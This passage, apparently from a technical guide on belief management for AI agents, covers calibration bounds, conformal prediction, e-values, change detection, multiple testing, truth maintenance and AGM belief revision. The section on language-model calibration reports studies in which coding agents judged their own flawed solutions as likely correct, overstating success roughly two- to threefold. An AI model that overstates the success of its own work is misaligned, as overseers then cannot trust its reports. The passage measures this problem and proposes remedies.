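This guarantee is less useful to a builder than it sounds. A randomly drawn figure is not really the agent's credence, and the bound on the error shrinks slowly. The classical bound on the total calibration error over T forecasts grows as T^(2/3), so shrinking the bound on the average error tenfold takes a thousand times as many forecasts. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered the exponent to about 0.663, which reduces the thousand to about 930. The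 forecaster also doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Alvaro Sandroni showed that this problem extends beyond calibration. If a test reaches a verdict in finite time, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass it, then an ignorant forecaster who randomizes can pass it too.

Foster and Hart offer a more practical method. Whenever the agent is about to state a figure, it replaces it with how often its earlier statements at that figure came true. If its 95% predictions have come true 85% of the time, it says 85%. Foster and Hart proved that, on any sequence, this eventually lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, up to a vanishing error. The corrected forecasts need not be perfectly calibrated, but the agent keeps whatever skill it had at telling cases apart.

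### Conformal prediction

For intervals, conformal prediction gives a guarantee that works with any prediction program, however bad. Say the ordering agent uses a neural network to predict delivery times and wants 90% intervals. In the version that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe, it would:

1. Take 99 past orders that played no part in training the network.
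2. Compute the network's error on each, in days.
3. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest, say 1.5 days.
4. Add and subtract 1.5 days from each new prediction, so that "five days" becomes "3.5 to 6.5 days".

The proof assumes that the 99 old orders and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any sequence. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If the network is poor, the intervals are wide but still have the right coverage.

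The 90% is an average over all orders. If four-fifths of the orders are domestic and the intervals contain the true delivery time for all of them, the intervals could miss it for half of the imported orders and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee no longer holds if the supplier changes its courier, because old and new orders are then not exchangeable.

Gibbs and Candès's adaptive form handles such changes. The agent keeps a working miss rate, α_t, which starts at the target α = 0.1, and uses it in step 3 to decide which past error to take. After each delivery it updates

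α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it. One miss therefore offsets nine hits. If α_t drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, and if α_t rises above 1, the interval is empty and can't hit. So α_t never strays far outside the range from 0 to 1, which is possible only if misses and hits stay close to one in nine. After T deliveries, the share of misses differs from α by at most

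(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

which comes to 181/T with these settings. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 deliveries and 1.8 after 10,000.

This argument doesn't depend on how deliveries behave or on the network. For example, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the intervals are built but keeps the guarantee, because the update of α_t stays the same. Oakes's result doesn't rule out this guarantee, which covers one overall average and not a separate frequency for every figure the agent might state.

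Long-run average coverage is a weak guarantee because it doesn't give any single interval a 90% chance of being right. An agent could achieve 90% coverage by reporting an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time, though neither is informative. In practice the method can do much better. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of twelve stocks, and its coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90% for all of them. Fixed intervals clearly failed to do this for four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

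Forcing the average miss rate too close to its target can make individual intervals worse. Because α_t moves after every delivery, the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating even when conditions stay the same. Even with ideal 90% intervals, the number of misses in 10,000 cases varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that an algorithm can guarantee long-run accuracy of about that order on every sequence and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction when the cases are independent and drawn from the same distribution. An algorithm that guarantees much tighter control has to distort some of its intervals to keep the number of misses close to the target.

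### How well calibrated are language models?

An agent can also prompt a language model for its confidence level and record it in the store. On very hard questions, these levels have been poorly calibrated. Scale AI computes calibration errors from the confidence levels that models output on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In the February 2026 results on the benchmark's reference page, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46%. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key may explain part of these results. The research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

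ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place. Always guessing at random and stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer at 0.105, but five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

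Coding agents have been far too optimistic about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models attempt 100 software tasks and then had the same models judge whether each solution was correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

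Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Fitting a curve from stated to actual success cut GPT's error to 0.01. But GPT's original forecasts were higher for a successful solution than for a failed one only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%, so most of its corrected forecasts were presumably close to 35%. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports the same problem with standard recalibration methods, whose forecasts collapse toward the overall success rate and are then of little use for making decisions.

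Newer models look much better calibrated when forecasting. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026, and let them search only material published before that date. The expected calibration error was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although their accuracy was nearly the same. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. Searching lowered the error for seven of the eight models. The coding and forecasting studies used different models and different tasks, so it isn't clear which accounts for the improvement.

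Some of the overconfidence seems to arise when the model puts its confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Training can improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating confidence that matched whether it went on to complete simulated household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

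### Does recalibration survive a change of task?

Calibration often holds when the language changes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that translating tasks into an underrepresented language changed GPT-5.4's calibration little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's somewhat more on factual recall. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, finds that miscalibration depends more on the task than on the language, and concludes that a new task needs its own calibration.

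Good calibration on one task does not always carry over to another. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, and the models' calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one set of questions lowered the calibration error on other sets by about 14 points on average, though a correction learned on the set being tested would have lowered it more. The transferred correction did worst on questions about obscure people and things. One of the methods in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

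Conformal methods can also fail by making the agent too cautious to be useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence threshold to decide which questions a model should answer. A Llama model answered 69.5% of the questions on a multiple-choice test when the threshold was set on that test, but only 28.8% when it was set on a different multiple-choice test. When a threshold set on one group of open-ended trivia questions was applied to another, the model answered none of them, even though the two groups look similar to a person.

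An agent should keep a separate reliability table for each kind of statement in its store. For a new kind of task, it can reuse a correction from an earlier one, but it should mark the resulting credences as unchecked until it has seen enough outcomes to fill in a new table.

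## How can ordinary observations show that a belief is wrong?

A reliability table can show that too few of the agent's 95% statements come true, but not which belief is wrong. To find out, the agent can check each entry against observations it would have made anyway. This is called a passive test. The entry "about 95% of calls succeed" applies to every call, so every order the agent places also tests it.

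### Surprise

The usual score for an observation is its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the belief gave it:

surprise = −log₂ p

With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. Under the 95% entry, a successful call has a surprise of 0.07 bits and a failed one 4.3 bits. If the entry is right, the agent's surprise should average 0.29 bits per call. If API X succeeds only 80% of the time, the average will be 0.92 bits.

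High average surprise is a sign that a belief is wrong, but normal surprise doesn't show that a belief is right. If it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, a forecast that always gives a 50% chance of rain has a surprise of exactly 1 bit every day, even though it misses the pattern.

### The rock-paper-scissors player

*Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* (Albrecht, 2016) describes a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors against a person who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. The robot assumes the person picks each move with some fixed probability, and its estimates settle at one third each. It then expects to break even whatever it plays, whereas a robot with the right model would win every round. Each of the person's moves has a surprise of 1.58 bits, exactly as the model predicts, so the robot never learns the model is wrong.

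Adding more hypotheses of the same kind would not help. If the robot spread its credence over a thousand fixed distributions, Bayes' rule would concentrate it on the one closest to a third each. The posterior only ranks the listed hypotheses against one another, and they can all be false. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that an agent with wrong hypotheses can get stuck in an endless cycle, always believing that it is taking the right actions to finish its task.

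Albrecht's remedy is to test the model during the interaction. If the model fails, the agent can change the assumptions behind it or fall back on a safe policy that needs little or no model. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, give such a test:

1. Record the other player's actual moves.
2. At each step, also draw a simulated move from the hypothesis.
3. Score how well each of the two sequences fits the hypothesis, and take the difference.
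4. Simulate fifty more sequences in the same way, to learn how large the difference usually is when the hypothesis is true.
5. Reject the hypothesis if the actual difference is so extreme that its p-value is below 1%. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true.)

In simulated games of 10,000 steps between players with random behavior, the test was right at nearly every step with most choices of score. It did badly when the score used only the overall frequency of each move, because wrong hypotheses can match those frequencies. None of the three scores that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried would help the rock-paper-scissors robot much. Two of them depend on some moves being more probable than others, but the robot's model makes all moves equally probable. The third uses overall frequencies, which are the same in the cycle as in the robot's model.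 A score that counted which move follows which would expose the cycle.

The test also missed many wrong hypotheses about players who adapt to their opponent. If a hypothesis is wrong only about how the other player would respond to a move the agent never makes, no passive test can detect the error. Accuracy improved when the agent moved at random and saw more of the other player's responses.

### Checking too often

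Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test produces a new verdict at every step, and they measure the share of steps at which the verdict is right. That share is different from the chance that a true hypothesis is never rejected during the whole interaction. An ordinary 95% interval has the same problem, because its guarantee applies to a single check and repeated checks raise the chance of at least one miss.

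*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates an experimenter comparing two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. The experimenter checks the results after every ten pupils per group, up to a thousand, and stops if the 95% interval excludes zero. The experimenter wrongly found a difference in 37.6% of runs. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted looking at whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

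With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) explains this by the law of the iterated logarithm. After n observations, the gap between the average and its true value, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n). That value eventually exceeds the 1.96 standard errors of a 95% interval, or any other fixed limit. But it grows slowly, reaching only 2.3 after a million observations and 2.5 after a billion, so the statistician I. J. Good called the objection theoretical rather than practical, though the 37.6% came from only a hundred checks.

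A Bayesian can reply that a 95% credible interval still has a 95% probability of containing the true value, however often the agent checks the data. This is correct under the agent's own prior and model, but it offers little protection against error if those are wrong, and the test is supposed to find out whether they are.

### Betting against a belief

One test lets an agent check a belief after every observation. Suppose the agent believes that API X succeeds at least 90% of the time, and wants to know if the rate has been more like 70%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each call, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the outcome under the 70% rate divided by its probability under the 90% rate, which is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a failure and 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 for a success.

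| Call | Outcome | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Failure | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Success | 7/9 | 7 |
| 4 | Failure | 3 | 21 |

The agent raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, which happens on the fourth call in this example. If the belief is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

To see why, suppose API X succeeds exactly 90% of the time. The average multiplier is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the agent is making a fair bet. If the success rate is higher, the bet is worse than fair. At 95%, for example, the average multiplier is 0.89. Now let the agent stop when its stake reaches 20, or after some fixed number of calls if it never does. No stopping rule of this kind can make an average profit from bets that are fair or worse, so the expected stake at the end is at most 1. If q is the probability of reaching 20, then 20 × q can't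 be more than 1, so q is at most 5%. This holds however large the fixed number of calls is. The general result, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, is known as Ville's inequality:

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Each call must have at least a 90% chance of success given everything that came before, but the calls need not be independent. If API X succeeds 95% of the time overall but its failures come in runs, this condition fails during a run, and the agent may raise an alarm even though the overall rate is above 90%. The network could also have caused the failures, so the alarm doesn't show which entry to give up.

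The logarithm of the stake is the total surprise under the belief minus the total surprise under the alternative. After the four calls above, this difference is log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. A belief fails this test when the same data would have been much less surprising under another set of predictions, even if those predictions are also wrong.

Ramdas and colleagues call the stake an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the belief is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values that stays valid whenever the agent stops. The average of two e-values that test the same belief is also an e-value, even if they come from the same data. If the two are independent, their product is also an e-value, so the agent can multiply Monday's result by Tuesday's. In the simulation with pupils, e-processes with a threshold of 20 gave false alarms in about 2% of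 runs.

### Choosing what to bet on

If the true success rate is 70%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly twenty calls on average. But if it is 85%, the stake tends to shrink, and the agent will probably never raise an alarm even though its belief is false. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an outcome occurs 55% of the time and the bet is on a rate of 80%.

The agent can protect itself by dividing its stake among several alternatives, say a third each on 85%, 70% and 50%. A sum of fair bets is still fair, so the guarantee holds. Any method needs a lot of data to detect a small error. If the rate really is 85%, for example, the third on 85% takes over 300 calls on average to grow sixtyfold, as it must to reach 20 by itself.

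Alternatively, the agent can learn what to bet on as it goes, as long as it places each bet before seeing the outcome. The rock-paper-scissors robot could count how often each move has followed the one just played, add one to each count, and bet in those proportions. Its stake against the one-third model stays at 1 for the first four rounds, then rises to 3.4 after round seven, 19.7 after round ten, and 39 after round eleven. The robot doesn't need to know about the cycle in advance, but someone has to decide that it should look at the previous move.

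The robot adds one to each count so that it never gives any move a probability of 0. If it gave a move probability 0 and that move occurred, its stake would drop to 0 and stay there. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm", and Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent the same mistake.

### Confidence sequences

The same bets give a 95% confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the agent can check at any time. The agent runs a separate test against every possible success rate θ and keeps the values whose stakes have never reached 20. The stakes in the test of the true θ have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true θ.

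If each test in the example of eighteen successes in twenty calls spreads its stake evenly over all possible success rates, the stake against θ grows to 1 divided by the posterior density at θ under a flat prior. It is below 20 for values between 0.59 and 0.996. This interval is wider than the ordinary confidence interval, which ran from 0.68 to 0.99, because it allows the agent to check at any time.

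### Noise or a real change?

A belief can also be true for a long time and then become false. If API X succeeds 95% of the time for a thousand calls, the agent's stake shrinks to almost zero. If the rate then drops to 70%, the stake takes about 1,200 more calls just to get back to 1.

Change detection solves this by starting new bets. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize two classical methods. If L is the multiplier for the latest call, they update the total M as follows:

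CUSUM: new M = L × max(M, 1)
Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = L × (M + 1)

CUSUM restores the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new stake of 1 before every call. Under Shiryaev–Roberts, the agent has added n units after n calls, so if nothing has changed, the expected total is at most n. An alarm requires a total of at least b, so the average number of calls before a false alarm (the average run length) is at least b. CUSUM's total is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so it has the same guarantee.

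This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because a false alarm will usually happen eventually. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the agent takes longer to notice a real change. With a threshold of 1,000, it takes roughly 45 calls to notice a drop to 70%, and with 10,000 it takes roughly 60. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 15 calls of delay.

To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the agent has to divide a single stake among all the times when a change might begin. Later start times get smaller shares, so later changes take longer to detect. One common scheme gives start time j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)). A change that begins after a million calls then gets a share of about a trillionth, which delays detection by up to 180 additional calls.

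A rule can average about 10,000 calls before a false alarm and still raise one immediately half the time, if it takes 20,000 calls the other half. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that methods like Shin and colleagues' can't behave this way. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t calls is at most t/b, so with a threshold of 10,000 it is at most 1% over the first hundred calls.

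These methods can also watch the agent's calibration. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, which uses the scheme of shrinking shares to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Farran compared it with standard detectors at their default settings on 10,000 simulated streams, each with an abrupt change after 2,500 observations:

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Average delay in observations |
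|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 |

The last two nearly always raised an alarm before anything had changed, so their apparent speed is misleading. ADWIN beat PITMonitor on both measures, but it has no guarantee for longer streams, so its 0.9% applies only to these 2,500 observations. PITMonitor was slow when the change at first affected only some kinds of input, with an average delay of 1,919 observations. It detects only changes in calibration, so it won't raise an alarm for a model that has been equally overconfident from the start, but may raise one when a model's calibration improves.

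### Two hundred beliefs at once

If the agent tests 200 true beliefs at the 5% level, it should expect about ten false alarms. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The agent then rejects a belief only if its p-value is below 0.00025 or its e-value is at least 4,000. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the agent now needs roughly 54 calls instead of 20 to notice that a success rate is 70%.

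An agent that can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of its alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995. The agent sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth is at most k × α/m, and raises alarms for the first k. With 200 beliefs and α = 5%, if ten beliefs had p-values below 0.0025, the agent would flag all ten, even if none met Bonferroni's stricter limit.

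The proof for this procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated in a particular way. Tests of an agent's entries may not meet that condition, because the entries often have common causes, such as a shared network. The e-value version, e-BH, works with any kind of dependence. It raises alarms for the k beliefs with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(α × k). A single alarm therefore requires an e-value of 4,000, but ten together require only 400 each. If the agent raises k alarms, each false one adds 1/k to the share of alarms that are false, and 1/k is at most α/m times that belief's e-value. True beliefs have e-values that average at most 1, and there are at most m of them, so the expected false share is at most α.

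*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that when an agent runs these tests continuously, an e-process may be valid only if the agent decides when to stop using data from that test alone. Suppose two logs record the same calls, one an hour before the other. An agent that used the earlier log to decide when to stop the test on the later one would be betting on outcomes it already knew. The agent can safely use other logs to decide when to stop if, given the current conditions, new observations don't depend on past ones from any log.

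Statisticians have recently improved on both procedures. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) presents a method that usually raises more alarms than e-BH with the same guarantee. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) improves the original procedure, also with the same guarantee. The new version never makes fewer discoveries, and on one dataset with 4,919 hypotheses it made 1,412 instead of 1,340.

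Watching many beliefs for changes is harder still. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove that no method with a finite average run length can limit the false discovery rate at every possible stopping time. If nothing ever changes, an agent that waits for its first alarm will eventually get a false one. They propose that the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. To keep the false discovery rate below 5% over at most 1,000 rounds, an agent with 200 entries would run a Shiryaev–Roberts total for each and apply e-BH with α = 0.05/1,000. The first alarm then requires a total of 4 million. If each round includes one call to API X, detecting a drop to 70% takes roughly 100 calls, or about 80 if the agent watches only the ten entries its current plan relies on.

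## Which belief should go when an observation contradicts the store?

An alarm shows that some entry is probably false, but not which one. A single failed call raises the same problem if the agent reasons in flat statements. Suppose the ordering agent assumes that its key is valid, the network is up and API X is up, and has a rule that a call succeeds whenever all three are true. A call then fails, and the agent's log doesn't record whether API X refused it or it timed out. If the rule is right, at least one assumption is false, but the failure rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed experimental prediction counts against a whole group of hypotheses, not any one of them.

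The rule is also an entry in the store. Strictly speaking it is false, because healthy connections sometimes time out, but the logical methods below treat it as having no exceptions.

### Doyle's truth maintenance

Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system (TMS) labels each belief "in" if the agent currently holds it and "out" if not. An "out" belief isn't necessarily false. If the agent has no opinion about the network's status, "the network is up" and "the network is down" are both out.

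Each belief has a list of justifications. *An Assumption-Based TMS* explains that a justification has an "inlist" and an "outlist", and is valid when everything on the inlist is in and everything on the outlist is out. A belief is in if at least one of its justifications is valid, though beliefs can't support each other in a circle. The outlist lets the system hold beliefs by default. For example, "the key is valid" can be in simply because "the key is bad" is out. Doyle's system counts such beliefs as assumptions.

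When the call fails, the system goes through these steps:

1. The three assumptions are in, so "the call succeeds" is in.
2. The agent adds "the call failed" and marks the two statements as contradictory.
3. The system follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the three assumptions.
4. It picks one of them as the culprit, say the key.
5. It gives "the key is bad" a new justification, with "the network is up" and "API X is up" on the inlist.
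6. "The key is bad" is now in, so "the key is valid" and "the call succeeds" go out.

If the agent later learns that the network is down, the justification from step 5 no longer holds, and the system automatically restores the belief "the key is valid". So a wrong choice in step 4 need not be permanent. But the choice is still arbitrary, because the justifications give no reason to suspect the key more than the network. The system also holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so the agent can't easily compare "the key is bad" with "the network is down".

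### De Kleer's assumption sets

De Kleer's assumption-based version, the ATMS, doesn't pick a culprit. It labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it, and keeps a separate list of contradictory sets, called "nogoods". The system maintains four properties of every label:

- **Consistent:** no set in the label contains a nogood.
- **Sound:** the conclusion follows from each set.
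- **Complete:** every consistent set of assumptions that implies the conclusion contains one of the listed sets.
- **Minimal:** no listed set contains another.

To label a new conclusion, the system merges one set from each premise's label, in every possible combination. It then deletes any merged set that contains a nogood or another merged set. In an example from *An Assumption-Based TMS*, x + y = 1 follows from {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 follows from {A, C} or {D, E}. Merging gives four candidate sets for the conclusion y = 0. The system deletes {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the known nogood {A, B, E}. This leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

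Now suppose that the ordering agent can also buy parts from a backup supplier, which it reaches over the same network without a key. The failed call changes its labels as follows:

| Conclusion | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| The call to API X succeeds | {key, network, API X} | Empty |
| The agent can order parts today | {key, network, API X}, {network, backup} | {network, backup} |

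The set {key, network, API X} is now a nogood, but any two of its members can still be true together. The agent can also tell that it could still order parts if the network and the backup supplier are working.

Further evidence shrinks the nogood. If a request to an unrelated site fails because the network is down, {network} becomes a nogood by itself. The system then drops the larger nogood, now redundant, and "the agent can order parts today" loses its last supporting set. If the request succeeds, the system no longer needs to assume that the network is up, and the nogood becomes {key, API X}.

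De Kleer developed these ideas partly through troubleshooting electronic circuits, where each assumption is that some component works and a contradiction narrows the fault to a group of components. Almeida and Casals list GDE, a diagnostic program built on the ATMS, among the few early systems of this kind used outside the laboratory. The ATMS gives the ordering agent an accurate list of the assumptions that may be false, but it doesn't rank them. If the agent has to act before it can run a test, it needs another way to choose among them.

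### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the problem from the other end. They asked what conditions any reasonable revision should meet, however a program carries it out. Their 1985 theory, known as AGM, grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it. Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of A, so K = Cn(K). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out three operations:

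- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes enough beliefs that p no longer follows.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to stay consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". To accept that the call failed, the agent first gives up enough beliefs that "the call succeeded" no longer follows. This step is called contraction, and it is the difficult one. The agent then adds the belief that the call failed.

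AGM revision has six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only p and what follows from p and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
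| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | The agent never ends up with a contradiction unless p is one. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates cover learning p and q together. If q is consistent with K * p, the agent should end up with the same beliefs as if it had revised by p and then simply added q.

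AGM also gives a method for contraction. The agent finds the largest subsets of its beliefs that don't imply the unwanted statement, selects the best of these, and keeps only the beliefs that the selected subsets share. With the rule protected, the three assumptions have three such subsets, each missing one assumption. The agent gives up one assumption if it selects one subset, and all three assumptions if it selects all three subsets. If it selects the subset without the network assumption and the one without the API X assumption, it keeps only the assumption about the key. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the revisions built this way are exactly those that satisfy the six basic postulates.

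### Entrenchment

AGM as described so far leaves open which subsets are best. Gärdenfors ranked beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how useful they are for explaining things and making decisions. When an agent has to give up beliefs, it gives up the least entrenched first. For example, a law of nature should usually outrank a single fact, and the ordering agent's rule about calls should outrank "API X is up".

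Not every ranking is allowed. If p implies q, then p can't be more entrenched than q, because an agent that gives up q has to give up p as well. "p and q" is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two, so credences can't serve directly as entrenchment, because a conjunction is usually less probable than either of its parts.

Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives the formula for revising with such a ranking. If ¬p < q means that q is more entrenched than ¬p, then

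K * p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

The agent keeps only the beliefs that are more entrenched than the denial of what it has just learned. Suppose the ordering agent ranks "API X is up" lowest, then its beliefs about the network and the key, with the rule at the top. When a call fails, the denial is "the call succeeds", which is only as entrenched as "API X is up" if the agent has no other reason to expect success. So the agent drops "API X is up", keeps the other three beliefs, and adds that the call failed. Together, these imply that API X is down.

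The agent has gone from believing that API X is up to believing that it is down, which a failed call alone does not justify. If its beliefs that the network was up and that API X was up had been tied for last place, the agent would have given up both and concluded only that at least one of the two was down.

### Objections and replies

The postulates allow far more forgetting than intended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can satisfy them while responding to every contradiction by dropping all its beliefs except the new one. One failed call could therefore erase the price list. Rohit Parikh proposed adding a postulate that protects beliefs unrelated to the new information.

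Success is the most controversial postulate. It requires the agent to believe whatever it is told, however unreliable the source. Almeida and Casals also find it odd that new information overrides even the most entrenched beliefs when it arrives but has no special protection afterward. Several versions of AGM drop this postulate. In Makinson's "screened revision", the agent rejects any input that conflicts with a core set of protected beliefs. The known facts in the ordering agent's store could be protected this way. In "selective revision", the agent can accept part of an input and reject the rest.

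*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) compares ways of revising numerical plausibility ranks. In one of them, each report makes the situations that conflict with it one step less plausible, so the agent may need to hear something twice before believing it. A designer can also keep Success and be more careful about the input. For example, the agent can usually accept "The help desk says that API X is up" safely, because that can be true even if API X is down.

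Another objection is that AGM loses provenance, because K doesn't distinguish beliefs the agent has evidence for from those it inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. They have the same K, but on learning that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. A defender of AGM can reply that Abe and Bob have different rankings. This works, but the reasons for their beliefs are then only implicit in the ranking, which makes them harder to inspect.

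The alternative is to revise a "belief base", a list of the beliefs the agent holds in their own right, and derive the rest when needed. An agent can contract a base by finding every minimal group of entries that implies the unwanted statement and removing at least one entry from each group. These groups are much like de Kleer's nogoods. Base contraction has its own postulates. Under one of them, Relevance, the agent may drop an entry only if it helps to imply the unwanted statement, which protects the price list.

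Belief bases also avoid the problem that K is infinite. Anyone who believes p is committed to "p or q" for every q, and no program can list them all. Levi replied that K describes what an agent is committed to believing, not what it has worked out. That is a reasonable defense of AGM as a standard of rationality, but a program still needs a finite store.

Another advantage of a belief base is that contraction need not satisfy the "recovery" postulate, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. They then learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, they must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though their only source for that is the novel.

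### Revising more than once

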